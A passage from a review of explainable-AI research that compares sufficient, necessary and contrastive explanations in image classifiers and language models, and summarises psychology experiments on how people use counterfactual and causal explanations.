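"Contrastive" here refers to yet another contrast, between what is present in the input and what is absent from it. Dhurandhar and colleagues set out to answer "why is input x classified in class y?", which names no foil, so the foil is whichever class is easiest to reach. By Lipton's standard, only the pertinent negatives would explain why the patient has flu rather than pneumonia, since the two illnesses share the other symptoms.

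### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets of pixels

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, treat each pixel as either visible or masked. They define three kinds of minimal set:

- A *sufficient* set produces the original label when we mask all other pixels.
- A *necessary* set changes the label when we mask it and leave the rest visible.
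- A *complete* set does both.

If masking is the only change allowed, the necessary sets are the CXps of the full picture. If the blank picture has a different label from the full one, the sufficient sets are the CXps of the blank picture, because they are the smallest sets of pixels that restore the original label when unmasked. Kelly and Chockler state that contrastive explanations are equivalent to sufficient sets, but this is true only if we start from the blank picture.

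A sufficient set is not always an AXp, even when pixels can only be visible or masked, because revealing more of a picture can change its label. In one example, a network labels a few pixels of a photograph as "ladybug". Revealing 10 or 20 more pixels (the paper gives both numbers) changes the label to "eft", a young newt, but the network labels the whole photograph as "ladybug" again. For the same reason, a sufficient set and a necessary set may have no pixels in common, whereas an AXp and a CXp always share at least one feature.

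Kelly and Chockler tested three networks on three image datasets, setting masked pixels to 0. Sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image on average, but they can be weak evidence. One network's confidence that a picture showed a washbasin fell from 60% to 4% when it was given only the sufficient set. Complete sets that restored the original confidence covered about 53% of the image on average. The program finds these sets by ranking pixels and revealing them in order, so smaller sets may exist.

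After the program masks a complete set, the network's label for the rest of the image can suggest a foil. When the program masked a colobus monkey's muzzle, the network labelled the rest of the picture "guenon", another monkey. The muzzle therefore explains why the label was "colobus" rather than "guenon".

### Concepts inside a network

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts such as "harbour" and "forest" as features, because single pixels mean little to people. It represents each concept as a direction in the network's internal activations and finds these directions with CLIP, a model that relates images to text. *Erasing* a concept means changing the activations so that they have no component in that concept's direction.

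An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the label no matter how many of the other concepts we erase. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the label. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the label, and erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed it.

With 150 to 300 concepts, there are too many combinations to test them all. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that once the network gives the original label, restoring another erased concept never changes it. This lets them check each candidate set with a single run of the network. The ladybug example shows that the corresponding assumption fails for pixels, but the researchers report evidence that it is reasonable for concepts.

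They compared three ways of erasing a concept. One makes the activations orthogonal to it. SpLiCE rebuilds the activations from a few concepts and leaves out the unwanted one. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting the concept. For cars that one network classified correctly, two search algorithms found these average numbers of contrastive explanations per image:

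| Erasure method | Search on each image separately | Explanations also shared between images |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 8 | 1,602 |
| SpLiCE | 16 | 56 |
| LEACE | 3 | 167 |

The searches had limited budgets, so these counts are incomplete. But the method with the most explanations differs between the two searches, so the number is weak evidence about the network itself. On two of the five networks, rebuilding the activations with SpLiCE often changed the label before any concept was erased, so a changed label can be a side effect of the replacement.

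The most common explanations were more stable. In most of the image groups studied, ten or fewer explanations covered every image. Some explanations were strange, such as "fairy" and "coal" for satellite pictures of farmland. Canizales and colleagues use such cases to detect networks that rely on irrelevant concepts. However, an inaccurate translation between CLIP and the network could also produce these explanations.

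### Why this word rather than that one?

A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, so the question "why this word?" has many answers at once. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Standard methods usually give the most credit to the last word, "from", because it requires a verb ending in "-ing", but that does not explain why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying".

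Yin and Neubig instead score each word by its effect on the *difference* between the actual word and a foil. If q is the model's score for a possible next word, x the prompt and x₋ᵢ the prompt without word i, the contrastive score of word i is

(q(fact, x) − q(fact, x₋ᵢ)) − (q(foil, x) − q(foil, x₋ᵢ))

One method erases a word by setting its internal representation to zero. Faster versions use gradients to estimate the effect of small changes.

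Here is an example with invented scores. The last two columns contain the contrastive scores for two foils.

| Erased word | barking | crying | walking | Rather than crying | Rather than walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 6 | 7 | | |
| from | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| dog | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| stop | 8 | 5 | 8 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |

"From" adds 4 to the score for "barking", more than any other word, but it also adds 4 to both foils, so it explains neither contrast. It still matters to the fact, because if "today" scores 6 with or without "from", erasing "from" would put "today" ahead of "barking". A word that raised *every* token's score by 4 would not matter even to the fact, because adding a constant to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out.

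This comes close to Lewis's account of contrast, since the score subtracts the word's effect on the foil. But a word that only lowers the foil's score gets a high contrastive score even though it is not a cause of the fact, as Lewis and Lipton both require it to be. The scores also do not guarantee that erasing a word would produce the foil. In the table, for example, erasing "dog" only brings "crying" level with "barking".

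Yin and Neubig tested their method on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. For example, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". In two language models, contrastive scores generally picked out the decisive word better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the decisive word and the predicted one.

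*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) had applied the same idea to text classifiers. The last layer represents the text as a list of numbers h and gives class i the score wᵢ · h. The fact's score minus the foil's is u · h, where u = w_fact − w_foil. The method keeps only the part of h that lies along u. The part at right angles to u affects both scores equally, so removing it leaves the difference unchanged.

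One classifier that Jacovi and colleagues studied predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such classifiers often predict "follows" when the two sentences share many words. Jacovi and colleagues removed the information about shared words and measured the probability of "follows" as a share of its combined probability with one alternative label, the foil. The share fell by 0.433 when the foil was "neither" but by only 0.006 when it was "contradicts". Shared words therefore explain why the classifier predicted "follows" rather than "neither", but explain little about why it predicted "follows" rather than "contradicts".

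*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses contrastive scores to investigate mistakes. It compares the first wrong token in an answer with a foil, a token that would have led the model back to a correct answer. Many mistakes had no obvious foil, and only about a fifth of 926 failures had a clear pair of wrong token and foil. Among these, the scores of the input tokens revealed a likely reason for most failures in tests of instruction following, coding and computer tasks. In one, a small model wrote a comma although the prompt forbade commas. The word "commas" in the prompt counted against the comma in a larger model, but not in this one. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained. On average, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to make the model avoid its mistake.

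### Can language models explain themselves counterfactually?

A user can ask a language model what would have changed its answer, instead of analysing the model from outside. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on this. The models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease, from two to four features. Each dataset contained every possible combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases, so the researchers could collect a model's answer for each case and find the true nearest counterfactual. They also entered each edited case that a model proposed into a new conversation to see whether its answer changed.

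When Mayne and colleagues asked models for a counterfactual, the edits usually changed the model's answer but were far too large. Edits by OpenAI's o3 always changed its answer, but to make a house expensive, it proposed the largest possible house in 46% of cases. When they asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer, most edits were too small. On the income data, the average share of edits that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, the share that exactly matched a nearest counterfactual rose from 2.9% to 14.9%. If a model used the loan rule, it would make the same mistakes by telling the applicant at (4, 4) that she needed (10, 10), or that (5, 4) would have been enough.

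Unstable answers do not explain most of these failures. For one model, 91% of the edits that failed on the income data also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Poor arithmetic does not fully explain them either, since the reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly. In 30 samples of one model's reasoning, the researchers found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answers. Telling the model to make these predictions raised the share of working edits only from 21% to 23%.

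Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, got better results with ordinary text. They asked ten models to edit film reviews, or sentences in a test of logical inference, so that the model's own classification of the text would change. Each doubling of a model's size increased the success rate by about 12 percentage points. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Asking a model to identify the important words first usually made its edits smaller and closer to what people considered relevant, but did not consistently raise the success rate.

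Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but the two studies set different tasks. Nobody can find the nearest counterfactual among all possible film reviews, so Kalyvas and colleagues measured only how much of the original text remained. An edit can keep most of a review and still change more than it needs to. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show how well current models would do.

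An explanation can also be useful without identifying the smallest edit. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much better other models predict a model's answers to altered questions when they can read its explanation of the original answer, and reports that the explanations help. An applicant who learns that income and savings both count can predict many of the bank's decisions without knowing that she was 2 short.

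## Which kind of explanation people ask for and use

Few researchers have tested how people respond to the explanations they define. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations for AI. Only 21% included any user testing, and about 7% tested a specific property of the proposed method. Psychologists have studied everyday explanation for much longer, and some of their findings suggest that people reason differently about contrastive and counterfactual questions.

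### What people compare

Hilton argues that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than". "Why did the US drop an atomic bomb on Japan?" can mean "rather than defeat it by conventional means", and the usual answer is that taking one Pacific island after another would have killed hundreds of thousands of people. The question can also mean "rather than on North Korea in 1951", and then the answer is that the US did not fear nuclear retaliation in 1945.

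When nobody states the comparison, people usually compare what happened with what normally happens. Suppose a train crashes on a bent rail. A slower or lighter train would not have crashed, but trains normally run at that speed and weight, so people call only the bent rail "the cause". Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, call a factor like the bent rail an abnormal condition.

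In one experiment, participants read that Sally bought something in a supermarket, that almost everyone else does too, and that she almost always buys something there and in other supermarkets. They concluded that nothing was special about Sally, the shop or the occasion. When a similar pattern of facts was about Ralph tripping over Linda on the dance floor, participants thought something was special about both Ralph and Linda. Hilton's explanation is that people add their own knowledge of what is normal, such as that most people buy something in supermarkets and that most dancers don't keep tripping over each other.

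The formal definitions for classifiers leave out normality. If a lower speed, a lighter load or a straight rail would each have prevented the crash, then each of the three factors is a CXp by itself, and a program that lists CXps would return all three. To choose the one that people mention, it would also need information about what is normal.

The wording of a question can change the comparison too. People tend to mention the roommate when they explain why a roommate chose to study chemistry, but to mention chemistry when they explain their own choice. According to Hilton, McGill found in 1989 that this difference shrinks greatly when the question is "Why did you *in particular* choose chemistry?"

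### Comparing cases and imagining changes

Hilton and Slugoski thought that an abnormal condition combines a contrastive and a counterfactual test. McGill and Klein (1993) separated the two:

- **Counterfactual reasoning** asks whether the event would still have happened without a particular candidate cause.
- **Contrastive reasoning** compares the event with other cases and looks for features that set it apart.

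Two experiments suggest that people are more likely to compare cases when nobody has suggested a cause. When researchers ask them to judge a particular possible cause, they may instead imagine what would have happened without it.

A loan applicant who doesn't know why she was refused would probably ask why the bank accepted other people but not her, which is Miller's bi-factual question. If she already suspected that her gender was the reason, she would ask whether the bank would have accepted her as a man. A CXp ("contrastive explanation") answers this second, counterfactual question, despite its name.

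Byrne and other psychologists have also studied which alternatives people imagine. Miller's survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, groups the influences on this choice under abnormality, timing, controllability and social norms. For example, when someone has an accident on an unusual route home, people tend to imagine the victim taking the normal route. They are less likely to imagine an unusual route after an accident on the normal one.

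Warren and colleagues point out that people also rarely change continuous quantities such as time or speed when they imagine how an accident could have turned out differently. But nearest counterfactuals often change such quantities, as they do for the loan rule.

Causal explanations and counterfactual thoughts also differ in content. When people explain a car crash, they tend to cite a strong cause, such as a drunk driver. When they imagine how the victim could have avoided it, they tend to change a background condition, such as the route home. After imagining a bad event, people spontaneously produce about twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. In eye-tracking studies, people look at one picture when they hear a causal claim but at several when they hear a counterfactual, which suggests that they understand the two differently. These findings support defining the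 two separately, but they don't show which definition an AI system should use.

### Four measures of a good explanation

Studies of AI explanations often mix four measures:

- **Preference:** whether people like an explanation or choose it over another.
- **Felt understanding:** whether they think they understand the system.
- **Prediction:** whether they can work out what the system will do in other cases.
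- **Decisions:** whether they make better choices of their own.

An explanation can do well on some measures and badly on others. The applicant at (4, 4) may like hearing that an income of 6 would have got her the loan, and feel that she understands the refusal. But she could not predict from this that the bank would accept (3, 7). If she has no chance of a raise, the explanation doesn't help her decide what to do either.

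### Counterfactual and causal explanations

Warren and colleagues tested 127 people with a simulated app called SafeLimit, which calculates whether someone has drunk too much to drive. It uses weight, units of alcohol, drinking time, gender, and whether the person has eaten. Participants predicted the app's answer in 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group saw a causal explanation, for example, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group saw only a description of the outcome. Everyone then predicted the app's answers in 40 new cases without any help.

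| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trusted the app more, but did not predict its answers significantly better. Accuracy differed significantly only between the counterfactual and description groups. All three groups did only moderately better than guessing, which would be right about half the time.

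This experiment comes close to comparing CXps with counterfactuals. Warren and colleagues chose cases in which changing one feature could change the app's answer, so that feature was a CXp by itself. The causal explanation gave the feature and its actual value, while the counterfactual added a new value that would have changed the answer. Knowing the new value should help most when a feature has many possible values, because people can guess it when there are only a few. But the effect of the explanations did not differ significantly between features, though a study of this size could have missed a small difference.

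People predicted more accurately when told to consider gender or whether the person had eaten than when told to consider weight, drinking time or units. Practice improved their predictions only for the first two features, which are categorical, whichever explanation they saw. Warren and colleagues suggest that a feature's number of values may matter more than its type, since the test cases included 60 different drinking times and 36 weights. If so, people have the most difficulty with features with many values, for which the logical definitions of necessity also differ most.

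Psychologists at Trinity College Dublin adapted the app for four more experiments and added a fictional app that judges whether chemicals are safe to handle. In one experiment, 177 people rated explanations of 16 cases and then predicted the answers in 16 new ones. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but predicted equally well with either. They were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals. Byrne, in *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems*, also describes a mismatch between what people prefer and how accurately they predict.

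In another experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases described themselves, and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. In the safe cases, their decisions matched the app's more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones, but in the dangerous cases causal explanations worked better. In both kinds of case, the better explanation mentioned the danger. A driver under the limit "would have been over the limit if...", and a driver over it "was over the limit because...". The benefit may therefore come from mentioning the bad outcome rather than from the counterfactual wording.

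These experiments counted a decision as accurate if it agreed with the app, whether or not the app was right. In the last two experiments, with 184 and 186 people, the apps were always wrong. People agreed with the alcohol app only 42% to 43% of the time, probably because they relied on their own knowledge, and the type of explanation made no difference.

### Full answers and answers about a foil

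*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* compares full and contrastive explanations of software agents' actions. A coffee-fetching agent's full explanation of why it got its own card contains six items (beliefs, desires and preferences), while its answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" contains two. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated plans, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly the same as full explanations grew beyond about ten items.

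The study then tested the explanations on people recruited online. After exclusions, it analysed 104 of 161 responses. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones, and a third got none. At the end, everyone compared full and contrastive explanations. The results were mixed:

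- **Preference:** people preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others. There was no significant preference in the remaining two.
- **Felt understanding:** contrastive explanations scored significantly higher in one scenario out of six.
- **Trust:** median trust was 3.5 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones for the robot, and 3.67 compared with 3.17 for the drone. Both differences were significant.
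- **Confidence that the system acted correctly:** this was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones in two scenarios.

The evidence for felt understanding is weak. Six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time, even if the explanations made no difference.

In two scenarios, people who got full explanations were also significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got none. In the same two scenarios, people preferred full explanations to contrastive ones. Trust did not differ significantly between people with and without explanations. The study measured how people felt and did not test whether they could predict the systems' behavior or make better decisions.

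People may sometimes have preferred the full explanation because the contrastive one used an unsuitable foil. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because this was equally relevant to both methods. Someone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at all would have needed that information.

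Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried to solve this problem by predicting the foil. Their system recommends exercises and uses a separate model to predict what a typical person would have chosen. It then explains only the differences between the two choices. They tested it on 628 people in five groups:

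- no AI
- an explanation that listed all the reasons for the AI's choice
- a contrast with the predicted human choice
- a contrast with a random choice
- a contrast with the participant's own first choice

People who saw the contrast with the predicted choice became significantly better at choosing exercises without help than people who saw all the reasons, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. They also improved more than people who saw a random foil, but the difference was only marginally significant, so it is less certain that the benefit came from choosing the right foil rather than from seeing a comparison or reading a shorter explanation.

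Buçinca and colleagues found that people who were asked for their own choice first did not differ significantly from people who saw a predicted foil in how much they learned or how accurate their decisions were, but they felt less competent and less autonomous. A system can therefore guess the foil without an obvious loss, at least in a task where many people make similar choices. The study measured only short-term learning.

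### Following advice after a refusal

People who want to reverse a decision need an explanation that helps them act. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos tested this in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025). Participants played career counsellors for students an employer had turned down for an internship. They chose courses to improve each student's skills and earned a bonus if the student's next application succeeded. The bonus was larger for faster plans.

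The feedback from the employer was either the nearest successful application or a list of the three most important skills in order. The program that produced the feedback did not know when the courses ran. In half of the tasks, the courses suggested by the nearest counterfactual fitted into two semesters. In the other half, they took three, although another successful plan took only two. For the 100 people in the analysis, these were the average numbers of semesters in successful plans:

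| Timetable | Nearest counterfactual | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested courses take two semesters | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Suggested courses take three semesters | 2.90 | 2.47 |

Success rates were almost the same with counterfactuals (78.5%) and lists (77.2%). Most people followed the counterfactual closely, even when this delayed the student. The list made it easier to look for an alternative, but 74% of participants still preferred the counterfactual, so preference was a poor guide to the quality of decisions.

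In a later experiment with 102 people, Upadhyay and colleagues compared the list with two counterfactuals shown together. The success rate was 88.1% with the counterfactuals and 72.3% with the list. When neither counterfactual fitted the timetable, people who saw them still produced slower plans. These results support offering several counterfactuals, but they also show the limits of explanations that describe particular changes without showing how one skill can replace another.

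### Comparisons that nobody seems to have made

Researchers have compared counterfactuals with causal statements and with ranked features. They have also compared full answers with answers about a foil. Mertes and colleagues compared counterfactuals with explanations that show which features are irrelevant. They asked 113 people to predict whether a fictional AI would call a historical document forged and to identify the features it used. The two kinds of explanation helped people understand different aspects of the AI's reasoning.

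Most of the finer distinctions between definitions remain untested. No experiment seems to have compared sufficient reasons with CXps as logicians define them, subset-minimal CXps with cardinality-minimal ones, Miller's contrastive causes with the later repaired versions, or interventional counterfactuals with backtracking ones. Miller concludes in his survey that people find causes more satisfying than statistics, but this does not settle whether a probability of necessity would help someone who already knows the cause.

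Nobody seems to have compared sceptical necessary reasons with nearest counterfactuals, so Amgoud and Cooper's suggestion that necessary reasons suit people better is still a hypothesis. A direct test would need features that take at least three values, and decisions that have a sceptical necessary reason.
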